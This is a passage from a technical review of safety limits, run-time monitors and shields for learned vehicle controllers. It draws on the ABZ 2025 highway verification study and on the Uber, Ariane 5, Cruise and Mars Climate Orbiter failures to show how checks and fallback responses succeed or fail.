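The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this problem in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations to the FAA. In a statement about the report, the NTSB described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and the experience of the crews, who faced multiple alarms and alerts at once.

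openpilot's limits depend on a similar assumption. A driver who is looking at a phone, or who doesn't understand why the car is turning, may need much longer than 0.9 seconds. But openpilot has one clear advantage over the original MCAS. When the driver presses the brake, the firmware blocks all further commands until the driver turns the system on again. When the Lion Air pilots used their trim switches, they interrupted MCAS only until its next activation. They could have disabled it with separate cutout switches, but first they had to recognise the problem.

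Air101 (2019) reports that the revised MCAS can operate only once unless the problem has been completely resolved. A limit on the number of activations works here because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A learned controller that steers a car has to issue a new command many times a second, so it can't have a similar limit.

### The hazards that fixed limits exclude

A fixed limit excludes a hazard if no sequence of permitted actions can lead to it from any state the vehicle might be in. A collision with an obstacle fails this test, but several other hazards pass it under certain conditions:

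| Hazard | Fixed limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong unit, such as 200 instead of 2 | range on the field | the wrong value lies outside the range |
| Damage from pushing the steering rack past its end | range on the rack position | the range matches the hardware |
| A slow shuttle tipping over in a turn | 1/r between −0.2 and +0.2 per metre | the shuttle can't exceed 5 m/s and can withstand 5 m/s² sideways |
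| A large change of speed from one wrong command | acceleration from −6 to +2 m/s² | the command lasts only half a second |
| Repeated action by an optional function | one activation per fault | the vehicle can do without the function |

The wrong command in the fourth row is off by at most 8 m/s², the difference between the two ends of the range. In half a second, this changes the car's speed by up to 4 m/s and its position by up to 1 m, compared with the intended command. If the car has that much room and the next commands are good, one mistake does no harm, but the speed and position errors grow if the learned controller repeats it.

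Fixed limits can do more if the learned controller only chooses settings for a conventional controller, which issues the commands. In the lane-keeping example, the sideways error x becomes (1 − kT)x after each period. If a fixed limit keeps kT between 0.1 and 1.9, the factor 1 − kT stays between −0.9 and 0.9. The error then shrinks by at least a tenth every period, even if the learned controller keeps changing k and T. The limit does not depend on x, but the conventional controller measures x before every command.

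This guarantee holds only in a model with one variable and no delay or crosswind. With two or more variables, switching between settings can make the error grow even if each setting is stable on its own. Engineers therefore have to prove that the conventional controller is safe for every permitted sequence of settings. If they can, a fixed range on each setting is enough, and the learned controller may choose any values within those ranges.

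## One highway controller tested, monitored and verified

The 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods set its participants a problem in which a neural network controls one car on a motorway, in the simulator highway-env, and must not hit the other cars. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, tested a network on this task, put run-time checks around it and then tried to verify the network. Few studies apply all three methods to the same controller.

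### The model and the proved condition

The formal model has one lane and two cars, each driving at 0 to 40 m/s. The controlled car makes a new decision at least once a second. The other car may choose any acceleration from −5 to +5 m/s² at any moment, so the proof covers a driver who brakes hard for no reason.

The model is more cautious about the controlled car's own brakes. They may deliver up to 5 m/s², but the proof relies only on a guaranteed minimum, which was 3 m/s² in the first experiment. Let v be the speed of the controlled car, w the speed of the car in front and g the gap between them in metres. The controlled car is in the safe set if

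v²/(2 · 3) < g + w²/(2 · 5)

The left side is the distance the controlled car needs to stop with its weakest brakes. The right side is the gap plus the distance the front car covers if it brakes as hard as it can.

The network has three outputs, for braking, holding the speed and accelerating, and the car carries out the action with the largest output. Holding the speed or accelerating uses up road before the next decision, so these actions require a larger gap. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the condition works out as follows:

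| Action | Gap needed, guaranteed braking 3 m/s² | Gap needed, guaranteed braking 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 26.7 m | anything above 0 m |
| Hold speed | 46.7 m | 20 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 86.7 m | 45 m |

For the same speeds and a guaranteed braking of 3 m/s², Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires a following distance of at least 86.7 m, whatever action the controller chooses. At 50 m, RSS would make the car brake, while Prebet and colleagues' condition lets it hold its speed.

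The theorem prover KeYmaera X takes about 15 seconds to check the proof for a car that follows another. The researchers also proved that a controller with three outputs never does anything the original model forbids, and used ModelPlex to derive the run-time check.

The guarantee has no time limit, but it assumes that the controller knows both cars' positions and speeds exactly, and that the surrounding software turns the network's choice into the right acceleration. It also covers only one other car at a time. A separate proof covers a car behind, where the controlled car may have to accelerate to avoid a collision. With traffic close in front and behind, the car might have to brake to satisfy one proof and accelerate to satisfy the other.

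### From 996 crashes to none

The first network had two layers of 256 neurons. Prebet and colleagues tested it in two environments. In highway-env's default environment, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard. In the second, the front car makes an emergency stop and the controlled car can brake at no more than 3 m/s². The reward favours speed and penalises collisions.

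The researchers also tested the network with a monitor and with a shield. The monitor checks the action the network has chosen and brakes if the action fails. The shield works out the permitted actions first and lets the network choose among them. Each combination had 1,000 runs, all starting in the safe set:

| Environment | Measure | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
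| Default | mean reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Default | runs with a crash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency braking | mean reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Emergency braking | runs with a crash | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

Testing this network only in the default environment would have shown a thousand runs without a crash. The same network crashed 996 times when faced with an emergency stop. According to the proof, it could have avoided every crash by braking from the start.

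In the default environment, the shield did not lower the reward, while the monitor lowered it by about 5 per cent. When the monitor rejects an acceleration, the car has to brake, even if holding its speed would have been safe. The shield can let the car hold its speed instead, and the car did so in 6.3 per cent of time steps with the shield and in none with the monitor.

The proof predicts zero crashes for runs that start in the safe set, so these runs mainly test whether the simulator behaves like the model. It did so only roughly. Fulton and Platzer's Justified Speculative Control, on which the shield is based, normally lifts its limits when the observed motion doesn't match the model. Mismatches were so common here that this rule would have switched off the shield in most states. Prebet and colleagues replaced the rule with a weaker check that only tests whether the car is still in the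 safe set. They had to relax that check too, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

The paper says that the monitor and the shield "provably" avoid the crashes. That is correct for the model, but the evidence for the simulator is 4,000 runs without a crash, half of them with a front car that hardly ever brakes.

### Thousands of counterexamples

Prebet and colleagues used VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, to check the 512-neuron network. The verifier, NCubeV, searched the safe set for states in which the network chooses an action that the monitor would reject. It ran for 3.6 hours and returned a complete list of 14,917 regions of such states. Checking only whether the network is safe often takes less time.

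A counterexample doesn't always lead to a crash. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m apart, and the network keeps the controlled car at that speed. The table requires a gap of 46.7 m at these speeds, so the state is a counterexample. If the front car brakes at 5 m/s² and the controlled car starts braking at 3 m/s² one second later, the controlled car hits the front car at about 6 m/s. If the front car doesn't brake, the cars don't collide, and the network may still brake at its next decision.

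Prebet and colleagues therefore used inputs from these regions as starting points for simulations. They found 538 crashes in the default environment, where the network had just completed a thousand clean runs. Braking would have prevented all 538. They found 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop.

They then trained a much smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, on more dangerous situations. About 80 per cent of its training runs started in the safe set, and in every decision period each of the other cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop. They also simplified the task by guaranteeing that the controlled car could brake at its full 5 m/s².

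In 1,000 runs with an emergency-braking car ahead, the 32-neuron network had no crashes and a mean reward of 16.08. Prebet and colleagues call this a notable improvement on the first network's 5.44, but some of the gain may come from the better brakes. The 512-neuron network reached 16.47 with a monitor and weaker brakes.

Verifying the 32-neuron network took 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 regions. Simulations that started in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in the default environment and 8,713 with emergency braking. The search covered up to four cars ahead, assuming that each car is slower than the one in front of it. This assumption excludes some dangerous situations, such as a queue where the third car stops and the second has to brake suddenly.

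NCubeV selected the starting states because the network makes mistakes in them, so these numbers show only that the failures exist, and none of them is a crash rate. For the same reason, they don't show that the 32-neuron network is worse than the 512-neuron one, which had 3,593 crashes under emergency braking. The verifier searched a different set of states for each network, with different brakes and a different number of cars.

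The thousand clean runs are also compatible with the counterexamples. They imply a crash rate below about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only for starting states like those in the test. The verifier searches the whole safe set, including states the network might never enter. For example, a network that always keeps 80 m behind the car in front may respond badly at 30 m, and the verifier reports this even if the network never gets that close by itself. Another driver could still cut in and leave a gap of only 30 m. A reachability analysis like the one in ReachECO would show which of these states can follow from a normal start.

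### Faults in the set-up

The ABZ specification describes a "brake" action that always slows a moving car. The agents supplied with the case study used a highway-env mode in which "brake" only lowers the target speed, here by 5 m/s. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. Similarly, "faster" can make the car brake. The proof applied to the specification, not the simulator's default behaviour, so Prebet and colleagues changed the configuration and trained new networks.

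The `acceleration_range` setting in the new configuration expects a minimum and a maximum. If an engineer instead supplies a list of the three intended accelerations, such as −5, 0 and 5, the simulator raises no error and spaces the actions between the first two values. With even spacing, the car would have accelerations of −5, −2.5 and 0, and could never speed up.

The results also contradicted the proof, which revealed another fault. From some of the 32-neuron network's starting states, the car crashed even when it braked fully from the start. This happened 181 times in the default environment and 40 times with an emergency-braking car ahead. The cause was Euler's method, which advances the simulation in small steps and moves the car through each step at the speed it had when the step began. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s needs exactly 40 m to stop. With ten steps a second, the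 method gives 41 m, and with a hundred it gives 40.1 m. The extra metre is enough for a collision if the car starts at the edge of the safe set.

With finer steps, the fully braking car no longer crashed in these cases, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained. In the other 4,671 and 8,673 cases, full braking would have prevented the crash even with the coarse steps.

The researchers also trace the first network's failures to its training. The other cars rarely braked, the controlled car always had full braking power, although the specification allows for less, and the runs started from a small part of the admissible states. A schema would have caught some of the faults:

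| Fault | Would a schema have caught it? |
|---|---|
| List of three accelerations instead of a minimum and a maximum | Yes, by requiring exactly two numbers |
| Speeds outside 0 to 40 m/s | Yes, with a range on the speed |
| "Brake" accelerates the car | Only with a rule that links the action to the acceleration |
| Time steps too coarse | Only if someone already knew how fine they had to be |
| Other cars rarely brake | No |
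| Full braking power in every run | Only if the schema prescribed weaker brakes for some runs |
| Too few kinds of starting state | No |

For the list of accelerations, two lines of JSON Schema would do:

```
"acceleration_range": { "type": "array",
  "minItems": 2, "maxItems": 2 }
```

A list that happens to contain two values, such as −5 and 0, would still pass. Separate `min` and `max` fields would make that mistake less likely.

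The "brake" fault is harder to catch because the word is a legal value in both configurations. An OCL rule could state the intended meaning:

```
inv: self.action = Action::brake implies self.acceleration <= 0
```

A check of this rule would have failed the first time the "brake" action sped up the car. The network's message contains only the action, and another component computes the acceleration afterwards, so the check would have to run after that component and read both values.

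### Other studies of the same task

Two other teams at the conference also added a run-time check to a learned controller. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues used the agents supplied with the case study in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. Their enforcer computes the RSS distance in each decision period and outputs "slower" if the actual gap is smaller than that distance.

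The cars crashed in 210 of 400 runs without the enforcer and in one of 800 with it. This comparison overstates the enforcer's benefit, because 200 of the 210 crashes came from adversarial agents that had been rewarded in training for crashing. Without the enforcer, the ordinary agents crashed in 10 of 200 runs, all on the three-lane road. With it, they crashed in none of their 100 runs on that road.

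The remaining crash happened because an agent detects only the four closest cars ahead, in any lane. The enforcer had no information about a car in the agent's lane until the agent was overtaking another car, and by then it was too late to stop. With two decisions a second instead of one, 100 runs of the same scenario produced no crash, though Bombarda and colleagues accept that rare failures may remain.

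They also tried a more cautious enforcer, which always keeps the distance a car at top speed would need behind a stationary one. With the values in Prebet and colleagues' model, this is at least 245 m, but the agents can see only 200 m ahead, so the enforcer brakes whenever it sees a car. Once the road ahead was clear, the enforcer stopped intervening, but the ordinary agent drives badly on an empty road and slowed to a halt. The car covered an average of 80 m in 100 seconds. A version that also orders the car to speed up when the gap is large covered 1.44 km, but it overrode the agent in 40 per cent of decisions.

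Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove that the enforcer outputs "slower" whenever the gap is too small. The proof does not cover how the car then moves, and in the configuration that came with the supplied agents, "slower" can make the car accelerate. There was one crash in 800 test runs, which suggests that this seldom mattered.

In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) have the agent rank its actions. A shield then takes the highest-ranked action for which a model checker finds no violation of the safety rule before the next decision. The rule is that the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, must never fall below two seconds. They report that the shield prevents collisions while only slightly reducing the distance travelled.

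The two-second rule is weaker than Prebet and colleagues' condition. If a car approaches a stationary one at 40 m/s, the rule is satisfied until the gap shrinks to 80 m, but stopping at 5 m/s² takes 160 m. Two seconds is just enough at 20 m/s. The rule is also satisfied when two cars travel at the same speed, however close they are, because their time to collision is infinite. Looking ahead only to the next decision can't fix this weakness, as the braking example showed.

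The crash counts from the three studies don't show which check is best, because the studies used different agents, starting states and behaviour for the other cars. The LS-Lab (2025) software repository contains Prebet and colleagues' complete code, and Tran and colleagues have published theirs, so someone could run all the checks on the same agents.

### Larger networks and real cars

Both of Prebet and colleagues' networks are tiny. They take five numbers for each of five cars as input, and the larger has about 73,000 parameters and the smaller about 700. The researchers shrank the second network because verification time grows exponentially with network size. Verification here must also cover the whole safe set, so verifiers' success with small changes to single images is little evidence that they can handle this task.

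The result for the monitor should carry over better to larger networks. The monitor reads the two cars' positions and speeds and the chosen action, so its formula stays the same whether the network has 700 parameters or a billion. A larger network may trigger the monitor more or less often, which would change the reward. The monitor also still needs an accurate measurement of the gap between the cars.

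Neither network passed verification, so the study has no example of a verified controller for this task. It also doesn't show how much networks trained in the same way differ, because it reports results for only one network of each size. But its warning about testing applies to networks of any size, because a test record without failures is weak evidence of safety when other cars in the simulator rarely brake. A larger network would also be harder to search for states in which it fails.

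Even if a network had passed, the program around it would still be unchecked. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) propose CoCoSaFe, a framework that verifies the code of driving controllers during development. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses the finite precision of real computers.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, verified a neural network controller for a small autonomous racing car with a laser scanner, then tested it on the real car. Where the surroundings resembled the model, the verification results correlated strongly with safe driving. The scanner also produced faults, and the researchers describe their patterns so that others can train controllers to cope with them.

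## What happens when a command breaks a limit

The monitor and the shield in Prebet and colleagues' highway tests applied the same condition but handled forbidden actions differently. A check only finds a violation, so engineers must also decide what the car does next. A bad response can cause the crash the check was meant to prevent.

### Five responses to one command

Suppose the car in the braking example has held its speed for half a second. It is now 35 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the state-dependent limit permits accelerations from −6 to about −4.9 m/s². The learned controller requests +2 m/s². The table shows what happens if the car brakes fully from the next command onwards:

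| Response | Command sent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reject and hold the last command | 0 m/s² | hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |
| Clip to the fixed range, −6 to +2 | +2 m/s² | hits the obstacle at 12 m/s |
| Project onto the nearest permitted action | −4.9 m/s² | stops with no room to spare |
| Take the next-best permitted action from +2, 0 and −6 | −6 m/s² | stops 1.7 m short |
| Hand over to a fallback that brakes fully | −6 m/s² | stops 1.7 m short |

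Holding the last command works well for a single corrupted message. If a car on an empty road receives 200 instead of 2, it can keep following the previous command for another few hundredths of a second. In the table's example, holding the last command fails because that command passed its check when the car was 10 m further back.

In a safer version, each time the filter accepts an action, it also stores the actions that would then bring the car to a safe stop. The car follows these if the filter rejects the next request. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark by Hanna Krasowski, Jakob Thumm and colleagues, describes this method for model predictive control, where the solver sometimes fails to find a new solution. In the example, the stored plan would be full braking, so the car would stop 1.7 m short.

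Clipping replaces a value outside its range with the nearest end of the range:

clipped u = min(max(u, lowest), highest)

Clipping a command to the state-dependent range gives the same result as projection when the command is a single number, but when it contains two numbers, clipping can turn a good manoeuvre into a bad one. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 20 m behind a parked lorry, too close to stop. The controller brakes at 4 m/s² and swerves with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². The car needs to move 2.15 m sideways to get past, and this command would move it 3.2 m by the time it reached the lorry. If a separate limit clips the sideways acceleration to 2.5 m/s² and leaves the braking unchanged, the car moves only 1.6 m sideways and hits the corner of the lorry at about 15.5 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² in a straight line would have reduced the impact speed to 12.6 m/s.

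Halving both numbers would preserve the direction of the combined acceleration, but the car would then move 1.4 m sideways and hit the lorry at almost 18 m/s. The filter has to check the whole manoeuvre against the lorry's position before changing either number.

### Projection, ranking and fallback

Projection changes the request as little as possible, which makes sense when the controller is nearly right. At 45 m from the obstacle, it reduces +2 m/s² to +0.92 m/s², and the car can still stop. But the projected action usually lies on the edge of the permitted set, which leaves few options for the next step. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe requests in a row could quickly make the permitted set very small. Small rounding errors also left their solver without a solution, so they recommend keeping a stored plan or a fallback controller ready.

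The nearest permitted action can also keep changing sides. Suppose a car may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but needs a sideways acceleration of at least 2 m/s² either way. If the controller requests 0.1 m/s² to the left and then 0.1 m/s² to the right, the filter raises each request to 2 m/s² in the same direction, and the car swerves back and forth as it approaches the obstacle. The filter can avoid this by choosing one side and keeping to it.

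When a filter applies several limits in sequence, as in Wong and colleagues' method, the order can affect the result. Suppose one limit requires at least 1 m/s² of braking, another requires braking and leftward acceleration to add up to at least 2 m/s², and the controller requests no braking or leftward acceleration. Applying the braking limit first gives 1.5 m/s² of braking and 0.5 m/s² to the left, while applying it second gives 1 m/s² of each. Both results satisfy both limits, but the second is the permitted action nearest to the request. In this method, an engineer specifies which limits take priority, and the network learns to choose or mix the orders that respect those priorities.

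If the controller ranks a short list of actions, the filter can go down the list to the first permitted one. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield does this, and picks a random permitted action if nothing on the list is permitted. The ranking works when the controller has made an isolated mistake, but if low sun has blinded the camera, the second choice is based on the same bad image as the first. The filter may then refuse a lane change to the left and accept one to the right that is harmless but takes the car off its route.

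A fallback controller doesn't need the learned controller's preferences. It is also quick, because the filter only has to find one safe action, not compute the whole permitted set. Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible replacement when that computation would take too long. The fallback has to suit the state in which it takes over, and the system has to recognise that state correctly. For example, full braking is a good fallback in front of a stationary obstacle, but it could leave a vehicle stopped on a level crossing.

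### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

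| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | about 20 m/s | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and finally "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | The system places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking for one second |
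| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the system starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 17.4 m/s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the system treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the system could recheck the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the system didn't alert her when the second began. After the second, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still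 prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would only sound an alarm and slow down gradually.

Uber's rule did more harm than the 7 m/s² cap. The cap was twice openpilot's limit of 3.5 m/s², though below the roughly 9 m/s² the car could achieve on that road. Clipping the necessary braking to 7 m/s² would at least have slowed the impact. Instead, the car did not brake hard once hard braking could no longer fully prevent the crash. The NTSB concluded that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

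The jerk limit also mattered, because braking needs 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s² under it. Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when the system recognised the emergency. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 17.4 to about 15.5 m/s. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, the car would have hit her at about 10 m/s.

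The design also relied on the operator to watch the road. She had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in the other three. Uber has since removed the one-second suppression, allowed the car to brake hard even when a crash is unavoidable, and kept Volvo's system on.

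### The loss of Ariane 5, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. Its software had no learned component, but the failure shows that the response to an out-of-range number can do more harm than the number itself.

Two identical units, one active and one on standby, measured the Ariane 5 rocket's orientation and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both ran a program that converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number, which was related to the rocket's horizontal speed, exceeded that maximum, and the conversion raised an error.

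The specification required each unit to report the failure, store the details and shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit failed for the same reason in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions, and the rocket veered more than 20 degrees from the oncoming air. The boosters tore away, which triggered the self-destruct system.

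The software came from Ariane 4, whose early flight path produced much lower horizontal speeds than Ariane 5's. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error but protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. The violation occurred because they assumed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements, so no test of the units used it.

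On Ariane 501, stopping the processor turned a harmless error into a disaster. The failed conversion belonged to a function that aligned the inertial reference unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, so clipping the number to 32,767 would probably have had no effect on the flight. The Inquiry Board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal" and suggested that the units could have continued to send their best estimates.

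Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if a random hardware fault has damaged it, since the standby unit is probably still healthy. But two copies of the same program fail on the same input, which is a good reason to build a car's fallback controller differently from the learned controller it replaces. The main computer also needed a way to distinguish diagnostic data from measurements. A required message-type field, checked before the data was used, could have provided it.

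### The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Fortune (2024) reports that the car stopped, classified the crash as a side impact, and then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m) and severely injured her. Cruise also puts the distance at about 20 feet.

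Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the investigation included a technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. These errors led it to continue instead of making an emergency stop. The investigation was not fully independent, since Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors (Smith, 2024).

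Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, because it takes the car out of traffic. Here, the car pulled over in response to a side impact that had not happened. Moving slowly to the side of the road would satisfy any ordinary limit on speed, acceleration or steering, so tightening those limits wouldn't have helped. The fault was the assumption that the space under and around the car was clear.

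A fallback manoeuvre needs its own check. After any impact with a person, the car should stay where it is until the system, or a human who can see the scene, has located that person. If the sensors can't locate them, standing still is usually better than moving, though a car on a railway crossing would be an exception.

### What the controller learns from a correction

A response also affects training if the filter is active while the controller learns. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm records each action with the reward that followed and adjusts the controller accordingly. After a correction, the algorithm could record either the action the controller requested or the one the car carried out.

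Suppose the controller requests +2 m/s² in front of an obstacle, and the filter brakes at 6 m/s² instead. If the algorithm records the request, its data will pair a request to accelerate with a safe stop. Training then does little to discourage such requests, and the controller may come to depend on the filter, without which the same request would cause a crash.

Recording the braking command avoids this false lesson, but it can disrupt algorithms that assume every action in their data comes from the controller's current behaviour. Alternatively, the algorithm can record the original request and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, which encourages the controller to stay within the limits by itself.

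In a 2022 benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone. They ran five versions of common learning algorithms, each from ten random starting points, with three types of filter: projection, replacement with a random permitted action, and masking, which restricts the controller to permitted actions from the start.

All three kept the system safe throughout training, while the controllers without a filter still violated the limits after their performance had levelled off. Replacement earned the highest average reward on the drone task. One likely reason is that random replacement spreads the controller's experience over the permitted set, whereas projection concentrates it on the edge. The penalty improved both replacement and projection, which then earned more reward on average than the unfiltered controllers. Recording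 the corrected action helped projection but hurt replacement.

The benchmark also reports that replacement intervened less than masking, but this comparison is unreliable because the researchers measured a different quantity for each. For replacement, they counted the steps in which the filter changed an action. For masking, they measured the size of the permitted set relative to its size when the drone was at rest in its target position.

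Masking was also at a disadvantage with continuous actions. The researchers' method stretches or shrinks the full action range to fit the permitted one, which must have the same centre. In the braking example, the full range from −6 to +2 m/s² is centred at −2. At 45 m from the obstacle, the largest permitted range with that centre runs from −4.92 to +0.92, so the controller can no longer brake fully. At 35 m, every permitted action is below −4.9, so no permitted range has that centre. Brosowsky's output layer avoids this problem because its two bounds can move separately.

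Other comparisons give different rankings. In Brosowsky and colleagues' 2021 cruise-control study, training was slightly faster with masking than with projection. In Prebet and colleagues' 2025 highway tests, choosing from permitted actions produced higher reward than replacing refused actions with braking. The best response seems to depend on the task and on how good the replacement action is, so results from two small stabilisation problems don't establish which response is best for cars in traffic.

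Wong and colleagues (2026) train their network with the projection built in, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the network affects the corrected action. They report that this method was more robust and found a valid action more often than safety layers that solve for all the limits at once. The comparison is between types of projection, so it doesn't show whether projection works better than replacement.

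### Limits that are too strict

A filter that forbids harmless actions can make a controller useless. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever. Training can hide this problem, because a controller that has tried only a very small set of actions may learn to do well within that set while having no data on the better actions that the filter blocked. A smaller action space can also speed up learning, so rapid progress during training does not show that the limit is well chosen.

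One remedy is to learn how early the filter should intervene. Wong and colleagues' network adjusts the constant κ in each barrier condition during training, then keeps it fixed while driving. A larger κ makes the filter intervene later. If the car holds each command for a whole control period, engineers should therefore cap κ and recheck the safety margin after training.

False alarms create pressure to weaken the response. Suppose a filter checks ten commands a second and wrongly detects an emergency once in a million checks. The car would brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving, which could cause a rear-end crash. Uber said it suppressed braking because of the same concern. After Uber's crash, the company reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (11 m/s).

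Requiring a violation to persist for two more checks would filter out many brief errors. At ten checks a second, this adds a delay of 0.2 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m. Uber's car travelled almost 19 m during its one-second delay.

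## Whether the checked numbers match the vehicle and the road

The check in the braking example assumes that full braking slows the car at 6 m/s². On a wet road, the tyres may deliver only 4. At 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle, the check permits zero acceleration, because the car would cover 10 m before the next command and then stop in 33.3 m. On the wet road, it needs 10 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 60 m. It begins to brake 35 m from the obstacle and hits it at

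√(20² − 2 × 4 × 35) ≈ 11 m/s

The check accepts the zero acceleration and, half a second later, full braking. After another half second, the car is moving at 18 m/s with 25.5 m left. Stopping now takes 27 m even under the optimistic model, so no action passes the check, but the car is already braking as hard as it can.

The proof is still valid, but for a car with better grip than the real one. The difference between the model in a proof and the real system is called the model gap, and any number the check uses can introduce it.

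### The wrong unit

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two programs used different units for the same numbers. Small thruster firings during the nine-month flight changed the spacecraft's path slightly, and a program on the ground reported the size of each firing. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface document required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45.

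The navigators aimed for a closest approach of 226 km on the first orbit. A later calculation with corrected values gave 57 km, but the spacecraft needed at least 80 km to survive.

The data model was right in this case, because the document named the correct unit. But a number in a file doesn't show which unit the sender used, and a value that is 4.45 times too small can still be in range. The same could happen in the braking example if a sensor sent the speed in m/s to a check that expected km/h. The check would treat 20 m/s as 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), calculate a stopping distance of under 3 m and permit +2 m/s². Words can also differ in meaning, as when the "brake" action sped up the simulated highway car.

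A second source for the same quantity can reveal such errors. NASA's navigators had estimates based only on the Doppler shift of the radio signal, which consistently put the spacecraft closer to the planet than their other estimates did. The team noticed the discrepancy but did not resolve it. In a car, a program could compare the reported speed with the change in position over the last second and stop running if they differ by a factor of 3.6.

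### Objects missing from the state

If perception misses an obstacle, the check has no distance to put into its formula. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a lorry's trailer that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, so neither braked. A braking rule that took its distances from the same perception system would have let the car continue.

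Logical rules on a perception system's output can remove contradictions, but they can't supply what the camera missed. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 such rules for videos of road traffic in *ROAD-R*, including one that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. They left out rules such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always obey them.

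The researchers tested six neural networks, which broke at least one rule in more than 90 per cent of their predictions. The researchers then added a final step that changes any forbidden combination of labels so that the output always satisfies all 243 rules. With this step and a training method that also used the rules, the best network's score rose from 30.8 to 31.8 out of 100. The score measures how well the network finds and labels objects, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough.

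The rules allow about 5 million of the roughly 2 trillion possible combinations of labels. A network that labels a red light as green still satisfies the rule about colours. Newer networks probably score higher, but satisfying the rules would still not show that their labels are correct.

### Old commands and small delays

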